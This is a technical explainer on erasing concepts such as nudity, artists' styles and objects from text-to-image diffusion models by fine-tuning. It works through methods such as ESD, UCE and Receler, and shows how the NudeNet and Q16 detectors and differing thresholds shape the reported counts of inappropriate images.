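# Erasing concepts from diffusion models by fine-tuning, and the problem of differing definitions of inappropriate images

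## How a diffusion model follows a prompt, and how unwanted images are counted

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture from a written prompt by starting with random noise and removing the noise it predicts, step by step. One well-known example is Stable Diffusion, which its developers released in 2022 for anyone to download. Such models learn to draw much of what people post on the web, including nudity, gore and the styles of living artists. Concept erasure changes a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it stops producing images of a chosen concept. A concept can be anything a description identifies to the model, such as an object, a style or a kind of content. Erasing one takes far less computation than retraining the model on cleaned data. But erasure also builds somebody's idea of what is unwanted into the model, and people disagree about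 which images are inappropriate. To judge how much that matters, readers need to know how a prompt guides image generation and how researchers count unwanted images.

### From noise to picture

Generation begins with an array of random numbers. A neural network takes this array and the prompt and outputs a noise prediction, which is an estimate of the noise to remove. The program subtracts a small part of that estimate from the array, feeds the result back into the network, and repeats. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual number of steps at around 50. The process uses small steps because predicting a clean picture from pure noise in one step is too hard.

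The network acquires this ability from captioned images. During training, developers take an image, add a known amount of random noise, and have the network estimate what they added. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the squared error of the estimate:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise added, $z_t$ the noisy image at step $t$, $c$ the caption, $\theta$ the weights, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's prediction. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, noise and steps. If the true noise at some position is 0.50 and the network predicts 0.30, that position contributes 0.04 to the loss. The formula scores predictions the same way whether the image is a nude or a landscape.

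Doing all this on full-size images takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the procedure into a smaller space, the latent space. They used an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a compact array (the latent) and a decoder network expands a latent back into an image. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8 and keeps four numbers per position. A 512 × 512 colour image holds 786,432 numbers and its latent holds 16,384, so the denoising network handles 48 times fewer numbers, and the decoder runs only once, at the end.

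The prompt enters through a third component, a text encoder that turns words into lists of numbers. Stable Diffusion 1 takes its text encoder from CLIP, a model trained on about 400 million image–text pairs to match pictures with their descriptions. Several of the measuring tools described below also use CLIP.

To make the picture stick closely to the prompt, developers add a trick named classifier-free guidance. In the last stages of training Stable Diffusion 1.4 they dropped the caption 10% of the time, so the network learned to predict noise both with a prompt (the conditional prediction) and without one (the unconditional prediction). At each step of generation the program asks for both and combines them:

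$$\text{guided} = \text{unconditional} + \alpha \times (\text{conditional} - \text{unconditional})$$

Suppose that for one of the 16,384 numbers, the unconditional prediction is 0.20, the conditional prediction is 0.50, and α is 7.5, the value in CompVis's example code. The difference is 0.30, and 7.5 times that is 2.25, so the guided prediction is 0.20 + 2.25 = 2.45. With α = 1, it would equal the conditional prediction, 0.50. Guidance is designed to move the prediction much further than that in the same direction. Erasure methods exploit the fact that flipping the sign of the second term pushes the picture away from whatever the prompt describes.

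Inside the denoising network, the words of the prompt influence the image through layers known as cross-attention. Each position in the latent produces a query, and each word (strictly, each token, a word or piece of one) produces a key and a value. The layer compares a position's query with every key, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and passes on the correspondingly weighted mix of values. Rombach and colleagues write this as

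$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where Q holds the queries, K the keys, V the values, and d is a scaling constant, the length of a query. The queries come from the image and the keys and values from the text. The other layers, among them self-attention, in which positions of the image exchange information with each other, do not take the words as input directly.

In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) generated two similar pictures of cars, one from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. Cross-attention contributed to the car when the prompt included the word, while self-attention contributed to the car's features in both pictures. A model can therefore draw an object that the prompt doesn't name, and an edit confined to cross-attention mainly changes how the model responds to the object's name.

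Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little more towards a new goal, changing its weights but not its architecture. Developers can update only some of the weights, such as those in the cross-attention layers, and freeze the rest. Ordinary fine-tuning uses new captioned images, but erasure usually has a different target, as Kim and Qi (2025) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise for another description, such as "artist", and training moves the edited model's prediction for "Van Gogh" towards that prediction. Because many concepts share the same weights, changing them to erase one concept can also change images of others. Researchers call this unwanted change interference.

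### Where unwanted images come from

Diffusion models learn unwanted content because it is in their training data, which are too large for anyone to check by hand. Stable Diffusion began training on 2.32 billion English image-text pairs from LAION-5B, a dataset collected from the web. The dataset's makers labelled potentially inappropriate images but left them in. Stable Diffusion's developers did not remove them either, though they warn of adult material in the model card. Schramowski and colleagues searched the training set for the 100 images closest to the phrase "japanese body" and found explicit nudity in about 90%, against an average of 22% across 50 countries. When they gave Stable Diffusion the same phrase as a prompt, more than 75% of the images were nudes, against an average of 35%. Although the prompt did not mention nudity, the model reproduced an association from the web and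 apparently strengthened the general tendency toward nudity.

A developer can intervene against unwanted images in four places. The first is the training data, which the makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered before training. The second is the weights of the finished model, which concept erasure changes. The third is the generation process, which can be altered without changing the weights. Safe Latent Diffusion, for instance, steers each step away from a written list of unwanted concepts. The fourth is the input and output, where filters can block prompts or withhold finished pictures. Stable Diffusion shipped with an output filter, but anyone who has the code can switch it off, and Gandikota and colleagues give this as a main reason for changing the weights instead.

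### Counting the unwanted images

To compare these interventions, researchers need prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The usual set is I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts", which Schramowski and colleagues published along with Safe Latent Diffusion. It covers seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Schramowski's team described these categories with 26 keywords and phrases, such as "bullying", "eating disorder" and "vandalism". In September and October 2022 they entered each one into lexica.art, a searchable gallery of images made by Stable Diffusion users, and collected the prompts behind the top 250 results. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts.

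Lexica's search used CLIP to match the keyword to the image, regardless of whether the prompt contained anything objectionable. A mildly worded prompt could therefore be included if its image matched the keyword closely enough. Perspective, an automatic scorer of toxic language, rated only about 1.5% of the prompts as toxic. A blocklist of bad words would have let nearly all of them through. Yet when Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated ten images per prompt, detectors flagged 39% of the results. This share, called the inappropriate probability, ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images.

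The I2P prompts were chosen because Stable Diffusion had already produced suspicious pictures from them. I2P is therefore a stress test built around a particular model, and the 39% does not estimate how often ordinary users get inappropriate images.

An image counts as inappropriate if either of two automatic detectors, NudeNet or Q16, flags it. NudeNet finds body parts. According to notAI-tech's *NudeNet* page, the current version has 18 labels for faces and for covered or exposed parts, and gives each detection a confidence score and a box marking its place in the image. Q16 covers a broader, less clearly defined range of content. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, built it by steering CLIP with a database of 2,941 pictures that 2,716 people had rated from immoral to moral. Training on the clearly good and clearly bad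 pictures yields a reference point for each class, and Q16 assigns a new image to the class whose point is nearer. Q16 is poor at detecting explicit nudity because the database contains almost none, so the I2P evaluation added NudeNet.

Q16's makers meant it to help people document large datasets. They set it to flag anything that might be a problem and expected a human to check the flagged images. On ImageNet, a standard collection of object photographs, it flagged 40,501 of about 1.3 million images. The largest groups were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, and 397 of the flagged images were of spiders.

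Without the human check, this caution inflates the count. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues warn that Q16 flags some unobjectionable images, and they estimate its false positive rate at roughly 9% overall and between 6% and 14% depending on the category. They based this estimate on the lowest scores in their results, those of Safe Latent Diffusion at its strongest setting, assuming without a hand count that most of the images still flagged were harmless. The estimate affects how one should read every I2P result. If the detectors flag 9% of harmless images and miss no inappropriate ones, a score of 39% corresponds to a true rate of about 33%, and a score of 13% to about 4%. A method that lowers the score from 39% to 13% therefore appears to remove two thirds of the inappropriate images but actually removes closer to seven eighths. Two methods that score 8% and 10% may not differ at all in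 how many inappropriate images they produce.

But the detectors make mistakes. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested them on about 10,000 images that three of its authors had labelled by hand, agreeing only moderately with one another. Q16 and NudeNet together reached an F1 score of 0.665, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses. In the hateful category, Q16 wrongly flagged 16.6% of the safe images and missed 30.6% of the hateful ones. NudeNet, which this field uses mainly to judge generated images, did worse on AI-generated pictures (0.596) than on real ones (0.650), and a common failure was nudity in the style of a painting.

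NudeNet also raises false alarms. In one test in *VisualErase* (2026), it flagged 36 of 118 images that an erased model generated under attack, while a stricter procedure found no recognisable explicit anatomy in any of them. NudeNet had flagged male torsos, censor-style blur and suits of armour.

Counts of nudity also depend heavily on detection settings, which are rarely stated alongside the headline number. Gandikota and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 on all of I2P and reported 796 images with exposed body parts, using nine of NudeNet's labels. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports 209 detections for the same model and prompts, using six labels and a confidence threshold of 0.75. The choice of labels can change the count substantially. For a different kind of image generator, *ScaleErasure* (2026) lists 1,042 detections on I2P, of which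 485 are armpits and 195 are bellies. Thresholds in papers from November 2026 range from 0.45, in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), to 0.8, in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026). The combined Q16 and NudeNet measure has also changed. For the NudeNet part, the I2P paper counts only exposed genitalia, while *SHIFT* (2026) counts any of nine exposed parts, including feet. Counts are therefore usually comparable within one paper, but often not between papers.

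Some researchers have started to replace both detectors with multimodal models, which take an image and a written question about it. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses such a model as its main measure of nudity. The wording of the question matters a good deal. When Qu and colleagues asked GPT-4V, an early model of this type, only whether images were safe, it scored 0.61. Spelling out their definition of unsafe content raised the score to 0.68, and telling the model to forget its own definition raised it to 0.71.

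All of these tools count content that should have been removed. To check that the model still generates other images well, researchers mostly give it ordinary captions and report two other numbers. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better. CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, and higher is better.

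## Fine-tuning a model to forget a concept from its name alone

Gandikota and colleagues presented Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2023, and papers on concept erasure published in 2026 still compare their methods with it. ESD takes a trained model and a short text, such as "nudity" or "Van Gogh", and produces new weights for the same network. It needs no pictures of the unwanted content and no description of what the model should draw instead.

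### Deriving the objective

A diffusion model gives every possible image some probability of appearing. Write $P_{\theta^*}(x)$ for the probability that the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, produces the image $x$, and $P_{\theta^*}(c|x)$ for the probability that the description $c$ fits that image. Gandikota and colleagues wanted an edited model, with weights $\theta$, that produces an image less often the better $c$ describes it:

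$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c|x)^{\eta}}$$

The exponent η is the erasure strength. Suppose the original model is equally likely to produce two images, a nude that fits "nudity" with probability 0.9 and a landscape that fits it with probability 0.1. The edited model should produce the landscape 9 times as often as the nude with η = 1, and 729 times as often with η = 3.

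A diffusion model outputs noise predictions rather than probabilities, so the formula needs rewriting in terms of noise. Bayes' rule replaces the denominator with quantities that a prompted model can supply:

$$P(c|x) = \frac{P(x|c)\,P(c)}{P(x)}$$

The next step is to take the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to the image, which is the direction of change that raises the log probability fastest. $P(c)$ is the same for every image, so it drops out:

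$$\nabla \log P_\theta(x) = \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\left[\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x|c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x)\right]$$

Removing noise from an array moves it towards more probable images, which is why these gradients are closely related to noise predictions. Tweedie's formula, a standard result in statistics, makes the relation exact: at a given noise level, each gradient equals the matching noise prediction times a negative constant. The constant is the same in every term and cancels. What remains on the right-hand side is the training target:

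$$\text{target} = \text{unconditional} - \eta \times (\text{conditional} - \text{unconditional})$$

This is classifier-free guidance with the sign flipped.

An online walk-through of Gandikota and colleagues' code points out that the derivation concerns images the model produces without a prompt, but training applies the target to the model's prediction with the prompt $c$. At η = 0, for example, the probability formula leaves the model unchanged, but the target becomes the plain unconditional prediction, so training would make the network respond to "nudity" as it does to an empty prompt. The derivation is a good reason to try this target, but it does not prove that the edited model ends up with the intended probabilities.

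### One training step

Training uses two copies of the model, which start out identical. One stays frozen and the other changes. Each update has four steps:

1. The program picks a random point in the denoising process. The trained copy starts from random noise, with the concept's name as its prompt, and denoises as far as that point. This gives a half-finished picture.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in the half-finished picture twice, once with the concept's name and once with an empty prompt.
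3. The program combines these two predictions into the target.
4. The trained copy predicts the noise in the same picture, with the concept's name as its prompt. The program squares the difference from the target and adjusts the trained copy's weights to make it smaller.

In the notation used earlier for ordinary training, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \text{target} \rVert^2\right]$$

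In the earlier example, the unconditional prediction at one position is 0.20 and the conditional prediction is 0.50. With η = 1, the target is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10. At the first update the trained copy still predicts 0.50, so its error is 0.60 and this position adds 0.60² = 0.36 to the loss. Gandikota and colleagues made 1,000 such updates, each on a single half-finished picture.

The method doesn't require collecting images, because the frozen copy's predictions supply the target and the trained copy generates the partly denoised images. The difference between the frozen copy's two predictions contains the information about the concept. To check this, Gandikota's team amplified that difference tenfold and passed it through Stable Diffusion's decoder. The images showed recognisable styles and attributes of the concepts in the prompts.

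ESD can only erase what the original model already associates with the chosen text. If the model associates nothing with a name, the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions is zero, and the target is just the unconditional prediction.

The loss also covers only one prompt. No term in it rewards the trained copy for drawing dogs or bicycles as well as before, so nothing in training limits interference. *CRCE* (2025), which proposes a different erasure method, criticises ESD for ignoring other concepts, both related and unrelated to the erased one.

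ESD is also inefficient, according to *GEM* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2026), because the trained copy must run part of the generation process before every update to obtain a half-finished picture. But ESD does not require anyone to choose an anchor concept, the harmless substitute (such as "artist" for "Van Gogh") that many other methods need.

### What the edit does when someone generates a picture

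The program that generates images still applies ordinary guidance, and this multiplies the effect of the edit. Suppose that training succeeded perfectly and left the unconditional prediction at 0.20. The conditional prediction is now −0.10, and guidance at 7.5 gives

$$0.20 + 7.5 \times (-0.10 - 0.20) = -2.05$$

The original model gave 2.45. Both values are 2.25 away from the unconditional prediction, on opposite sides, so a prompt for the erased concept now pushes the picture away from that concept about as strongly as it used to pull the picture towards it.

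The assumption that the unconditional prediction stays fixed is a convenience. The loss does not constrain that prediction, which depends partly on the weights being trained.

Stable Diffusion users can get a similar effect without changing any weights by entering a negative prompt, which names something for the program to steer away from during generation. Negative prompts, like Safe Latent Diffusion, are easy to switch off, so Gandikota and colleagues trained the steering into the model's weights.

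### Which weights to change

ESD has two main versions, which use the same loss to train different parts of the network. The choice of which parts to train affects how widely the erasure spreads.

ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so the edit acts mainly on prompts that name the concept. This suits a case where one artist wants their style removed and others do not. ESD-u, where "u" stands for "unconditional", changes the other layers instead. A number at the end of the name gives the erasure strength, so ESD-u-3 means η = 3.

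Gandikota and colleagues compared ESD-u and ESD-x by using each to erase "Van Gogh". ESD-u also removed features of Van Gogh's style from pictures in other artists' styles. ESD-x removed his style when the prompt included his name and changed those pictures much less.

For nudity, ESD-u is preferred instead, because many prompts produce nudity without mentioning it, as the I2P benchmark shows. At the same strength, η = 3, the share of images from I2P's sexual category that were flagged fell from 35% to 23% with ESD-x and to 12% with ESD-u. ESD-u's training used only the word "nudity", but the layers it changed help draw a body whether or not the prompt contains that word.

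### Erasing nudity

All the experiments in this and the next three subsections date from 2023 and use Stable Diffusion 1.4, now an old model. For the main nudity test, Gandikota's team trained ESD-u with η = 1 and generated one image for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts. NudeNet detected exposed body parts in 796 of the original model's images and 134 of the edited model's, or 83% fewer.

Stable Diffusion 2.0, despite its filtered training data, produced 417 such images on the same prompts, more than the edited model. Some explicit pictures may have got through the filter, or the model may have assembled nudity from pictures that the filter was right to keep. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained separately, not edited from 1.4. It does show that a model trained with filtering on that scale still produced about half as many such images as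 the unfiltered model, while a small edit to the unfiltered model removed most of them.

NudeNet's errors affect these counts. Gandikota's team noticed that it often reported male genitalia where there were none, so they checked that category by hand. They found that ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion had removed all the male genitalia, and that Stable Diffusion 2.0 had removed 60%.

### Erasing an artist's style

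Style is a matter of judgement, so the researchers asked people to assess the pictures in this test. They chose five styles that Stable Diffusion users had reportedly imitated, those of four contemporary artists (Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin and Kilian Eng) and the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. They erased each style with ESD-x and generated pictures from prompts such as "Art by [artist]".

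Thirteen participants each gave about 170 ratings. For each rating, they saw five real works by an artist and one other image, and scored from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made that image. Genuine works by the artist averaged only 3.85. Images from the unedited model averaged 3.21, about the same as real works by a different human artist with a similar style (3.16).

The researchers then tested three ways of removing a style. They also had participants rate pictures in an artist's style after the removal of somebody else's, to measure interference:

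| Method | Rating after removing this artist | Rating after removing another artist |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 1.12 (± 0.06) | 2.92 (± 0.18) |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 2.00 (± 0.14) | 2.50 (± 0.16) |
| Negative prompt | 2.22 (± 0.16) | 2.44 (± 0.15) |

A score of 1.12 is close to the lowest possible and far below the 3.16 that participants gave to similar human artists, so the edited model lost more than the features that distinguish Kinkade from other painters of cosy cottages. This fits the formula for the target, which pushes the picture away from the style instead of stopping at a neutral one.

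In the right-hand column, where a higher score is better, ESD-x again did best. The average still fell from 3.21 to 2.92, which most likely reflects a small loss, although the error margins just overlap. Gandikota and colleagues conclude at one point that their method does not interfere with other styles, which seems too strong.

A second measurement gave a similar result. LPIPS is an automatic score for how different two images look, with 0 meaning identical. The researchers erased ten styles and used LPIPS to compare pictures from the same prompt before and after each edit. Pictures in the erased style changed by 0.31 to 0.47, and pictures in other styles by 0.15 to 0.26. When they erased Caravaggio, the scores were 0.31 and 0.21, so the other styles changed about two thirds as much as Caravaggio's. Harmless changes, such as a tree in a different place, also raise the LPIPS score, which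 may be why the human ratings look better.

### Erasing objects

Objects allow a cleaner test, because a standard image classifier can check whether an image contains the object in the prompt. Gandikota's team took ten easily recognised classes from ImageNet and trained ten ESD-u models, each with one class erased. Each model then generated 500 images of each class from the prompt "an image of a [class name]", and the classifier labelled them.

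For the original model, the classifier's answer matched the prompt 78.2% of the time. After erasure it matched 12.6% of the time for the erased class and 63.2% for the other nine. The averages cover a wide range:

| Erased class | Erased class, before → after | Other nine classes, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.6% → 0.4% | 75.8% → 49.4% |
| Golf ball | 97.4% → 5.8% | 76.1% → 65.6% |
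| Garbage truck | 85.4% → 10.4% | 77.4% → 51.5% |
| Parachute | 98.0% → 23.8% | 76.0% → 65.4% |
| Cassette player | 15.6% → 0.6% | 85.1% → 64.5% |

Fine-tuning removed the French horn almost completely, but it also reduced the model's accuracy on the other classes by about a third. It is not obvious why removing a French horn should spoil pictures of golf balls and fish, or do more damage than removing a parachute. The cassette player result is weak evidence that the method works, because the original model could rarely draw one that the classifier recognised. Churches were the hardest to remove, and the classifier still recognised one in 54.2% of the images, down from 73.8%.

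These losses are much larger than those in the artist study. Part of the reason is probably the choice of weights, since the object tests used ESD-u and the artist tests used ESD-x.

### Choosing the erasure strength

A larger η moves the target further from both the concept and anything the original model would have predicted. Gandikota's team trained three models to erase "nudity" at different strengths. They counted nudity on I2P, then had each model generate 1,000 images of each of the ten object classes. The table also gives the guided prediction from the running example and the FID score (lower is better) on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The unedited model's guided prediction was 2.45 and its FID was 14.50.

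| η | Guided prediction in the example | Nudity removed | Reduction in object accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.05 | 83% | 7% | 13.68 |
| 3 | −6.55 | 88% | 14% | 17.27 |
| 10 | −22.30 | 92% | 34% | – |

Most of the reduction in nudity comes at η = 1. Raising η from 1 to 10 cuts the remaining nudity from 17% of the original amount to 8%, which is about 70 fewer images across the 4,703 I2P prompts, but it increases the damage to unrelated objects, such as garbage trucks, almost fivefold. That might be acceptable in a picture-making app for children, but probably not in a general-purpose model.

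At η = 1 the FID was slightly better than the unedited model's. The researchers suggest that this is because COCO contains no nudity, so images from a model that avoids nudity resemble COCO slightly more closely. CLIP scores barely changed at the two lower strengths (0.1585 and 0.1586, against 0.1592 before editing). Neither measure reflects the 7% fall in object accuracy at η = 1, so papers that report only FID and CLIP score as evidence that an erasure did no harm should be read with caution.

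### The same target on newer models

Grebe and colleagues observe that much of the research on concept erasure still targets older models like Stable Diffusion 1.4, while the strongest open image generators now use a different design. Models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux predict a velocity, the direction to move from noise towards an image, instead of the noise. The ESD target is easily adapted to these models by replacing noise predictions with velocities.

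The choice of weights does not carry over as easily. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how these newer models turn the prompt and the image into sequences and process them together in shared attention blocks. They have no separate cross-attention layers for ESD-x to change. The paper still uses a loss modelled on ESD's, but combines it with terms that protect unrelated concepts.

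Without such additions, ESD does poorly on at least one newer model. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) reports a test on FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of Flux, with all 4,703 I2P prompts. The unedited model's images contained 602 exposed body parts, a count that can't be compared with the 796 above, which counts images. ESD lowered the count by 30%, to 419, and the paper's own method lowered it to 53. In *FlowErase-OPD*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used ESD to erase twelve concepts at once, and 482 exposed body parts remained.

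*FlowErase-RL* reports even worse results for ESD on objects. Accuracy fell to 55% of its original level on both the erased class and the classes meant to be kept, so the edit damaged the model without singling out its target. But ESD did as well as the paper's new method on Van Gogh's style, and a classifier recognised the style in only 4% of the images.

These figures come from papers promoting a competing method, and they use the settings from ESD's published code, which Gandikota's team chose for Stable Diffusion. The tests also set guidance to 1, where the guided prediction is the same as the conditional one. In the running example, the edited model would then give −0.10 instead of −2.05, so generation would no longer multiply the effect of the edit. This might explain some of ESD's weakness at erasing nudity, though not the damage to other objects.

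*Obliviate* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) extended the ESD target to autoregressive models, which build a picture from a long sequence of small pieces (tokens), predicting each piece from the ones before it. The ESD formula is applied to the scores that the model gives to each possible next piece. A direct translation failed because the conditional and unconditional predictions came from two separately generated pictures, which soon had little in common. Training on the difference between them ruined the model's images well before it erased the concept. Computing both predictions on the same partial picture, as ESD had always done, solved most of the problem. On the model Liquid, the share of I2P images with detected nudity fell from 17.8% to 5.3%.

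The trade-off in η appeared again on another model, Emu3-Gen. Doubling η from 1 to 2 lowered the share of I2P images with nudity only from 1.2% to 0.9%, while FID rose from 15.3 to 25.6. The useful range of η differs between models, and Shakibania and colleagues settled on 1 for Emu3-Gen, 2 for Liquid and 10 for Janus-Pro.

The wording of the erased concept also affected the results. Erasing explicit content from Emu3-Gen with a simple prompt left detectable nudity in 27.8% of images, averaged over four sets of test prompts, while using a fuller description left it in 4.8%. For a brand, the simple prompt worked better. Erasing "Coca-Cola logo" left the logo in 4.1% of images, while erasing a description of flowing white handwritten lettering on a red background left it in 91.2%.

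## Other ways to write an erasure into the weights

ESD pushes a model away from a concept without specifying what the model should draw instead. Other methods specify a replacement, calculate the new weights directly, or keep the original weights and add a small module. Since 2025, researchers have also defined the unwanted concept with pictures or with features found inside the network, rather than with words alone.

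### Choosing what the model draws instead

Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, map the unwanted concept to an anchor concept. To erase Grumpy Cat, a cat famous on the internet, they trained the model to respond to its name as it responds to "cat". They had ChatGPT write 200 prompts containing "cat", generated 1,000 images from those prompts, and then changed "cat" to "Grumpy Cat" in each prompt. Training adds noise to one of the images and compares the model's predictions for the two versions of its prompt:

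$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[w_t \lVert \text{sg}(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, a, t)) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \rVert\right]$$

Here $a$ is the anchor prompt, $c$ is the prompt with the unwanted concept, and $w_t$ is a step-dependent weight. The symbol sg (stop-gradient) means training treats the anchor prediction as fixed and adjusts only the response to "Grumpy Cat". Training could still spoil images of ordinary cats because that name contains the word "cat", so the researchers added the usual training loss on ordinary cat images. The procedure takes about five minutes per concept.

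The same method can stop a model from reproducing its training images. For eight prompts that often produced near-copies of a training image, the researchers used paraphrases of each prompt as the anchor. The average share of near-copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3%.

Anchors are easy to find for a particular cat or painter. When Kumari's team replaced "cat" with "British Shorthair cat" or "Felidae", the erasure still worked. But Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, point out that it is unclear what should replace "violence" or "nudity". Their method, safe self-distillation, uses the empty prompt as the target:

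$$L = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \text{sg}(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)) \rVert^2$$

This is close to ESD with η = 0, except that the target comes from the model being trained rather than a frozen copy. To limit damage to other images, the researchers keep a running average of the weights during training and use it as the finished model.

The running example shows how much the target matters once guidance multiplies it. The unconditional prediction is still 0.20, and we assume the anchor's prediction is 0.40.

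| Training target | Prediction for the concept | Guided prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.50 | 2.45 |
| Anchor concept | 0.40 | 1.70 |
| Empty prompt | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| ESD, η = 1 | −0.10 | −2.05 |

Training the concept's name to match an anchor makes guidance pull the picture towards that harmless concept. If the name is trained to match the empty prompt instead, guidance has no difference to multiply, so the name has no effect on the picture.

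Despite its milder target, self-distillation erased more nudity than ESD in a test by Kim and colleagues. They generated 5,000 images from prompts of the form "[country] body", and NudeNet detected nudity in 74% of the original model's images. The share was 14% after ESD-x, 43% after ESD-u (both with η = 3) and 1.7% after self-distillation. ESD-x removed more nudity than ESD-u on these prompts, the reverse of the result on I2P. One explanation is that these short prompts all contain "body", a word associated with nudity, so changing how the model responds to words removes much of it.

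### Solving for the weights directly

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, do without training. Their method, UCE, edits the two matrices in each cross-attention layer that turn a word's embedding (its list of numbers from the text encoder) into a key and a value. The user lists concepts to edit, E, and concepts to preserve, P. For each matrix, UCE then finds the new version $W$ that minimises

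$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2$$

The first sum pulls the output for each edited concept towards a chosen target $v_i^*$. For an artist's style, the target is the old matrix's output for a word such as "art", and for nudity it is the output for the empty prompt. The second sum keeps the outputs for the preserved concepts close to their old values.

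Both sums are squared errors of a linear function, so the minimum has an exact formula. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero and rearranging gives

$$W = \left(\sum_{E} v_i^* c_i^T + \sum_{P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^T\right)\left(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^T + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^T\right)^{-1}$$

A computer can evaluate this in less than a minute.

As a toy example of the edit, suppose embeddings have only two numbers and the old matrix is the single row (2, 1). "Van Gogh" is (1, 1), which gives an output of 3, and "art" is (1, 0), which gives 2. Mapping Van Gogh to art while preserving art produces the new row (2, 0), which gives 2 for both. But if "Monet" is (1, 0.5), its output also drops unintentionally, from 2.5 to 2. If Monet is added to the preserved list, the best compromise is about (2.17, 0), which gives 2.17 for all three and matches none of the three targets exactly. Embeddings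 in Stable Diffusion 1 have 768 numbers, which leaves far more room to separate concepts, but that room is still limited.

The formula also requires the second bracket to be invertible, so the listed concepts must span the embedding space. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes an extra term in the objective that guarantees invertibility, and develops an iterative version of UCE that produces a sparse matrix.

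On the ten object classes used to test ESD, UCE erased the target object more thoroughly than ESD-u and affected the other classes less, even without a list of concepts to preserve. The classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of images on average, about a fifth as often as after ESD-u. Even for churches, the hardest class for ESD-u to erase, the rate fell to 8.4%. Accuracy on the other nine classes was 79.8%, slightly above the unedited model's, while ESD-u had lowered it by 15 points.

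UCE did less well on nudity, reducing detected nudity on I2P by 49%, against 64% for ESD-u in the same comparison. Like ESD-x, it changes only how the network processes words. But UCE altered ordinary pictures less than ESD-u did, with an LPIPS change of 0.12 against 0.23 on images generated from COCO captions.

### Adding a small module

A third group of methods freezes the original network and trains a small addition to it. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) places an "eraser" after every cross-attention layer and adds its output to the layer's own. Each eraser has two linear layers with an activation function between them. The first layer reduces the dimension of the data and the second restores it (*Erasing More Than Intended?*, 2025). Together, the erasers are 0.37% of the size of the denoising network.

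Receler trains the erasers on the ESD target and adds two refinements. The first uses the cross-attention weights to find where the concept appears in the image, and penalises the erasers for changing anything outside that area. The second alternates between training the erasers and searching for artificial prompts that bring the concept back, so that the erasers learn to suppress it under those prompts as well.

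Huang's team compared several methods on ten everyday classes of animals and vehicles. They used plain prompts ("a photo of a dog") and paraphrases written by ChatGPT, such as "stealth bomber" for an aeroplane. The table gives the percentage of images in which an object detector found the object.

| Method | Erased object, plain prompts | Erased object, paraphrases | Other nine objects |
|---|---|---|---|
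| Unedited model | 96.1 | 87.9 | 87.9 |
| Anchor mapping | 88.5 | 80.2 | 86.0 |
| ESD | 17.1 | 39.9 | 75.9 |
| UCE | 17.1 | 42.4 | 81.6 |
| Receler | 14.9 | 17.6 | 82.1 |

Anchor mapping barely worked here, perhaps because it suits narrow concepts better. "Cat" is a safe substitute for Grumpy Cat, but a broad substitute for "dog", such as "animal", may still produce dogs. The other methods did about equally well on plain prompts, but Receler did better on paraphrased ones.

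The module accounts for only a small part of that advantage. When Huang and colleagues trained the whole network on the ESD target, the detector found the erased object in 39.4% of images from paraphrased prompts. Training only the erasers on the same target lowered this to 34.9%, and the two refinements together lowered it to 17.6%.

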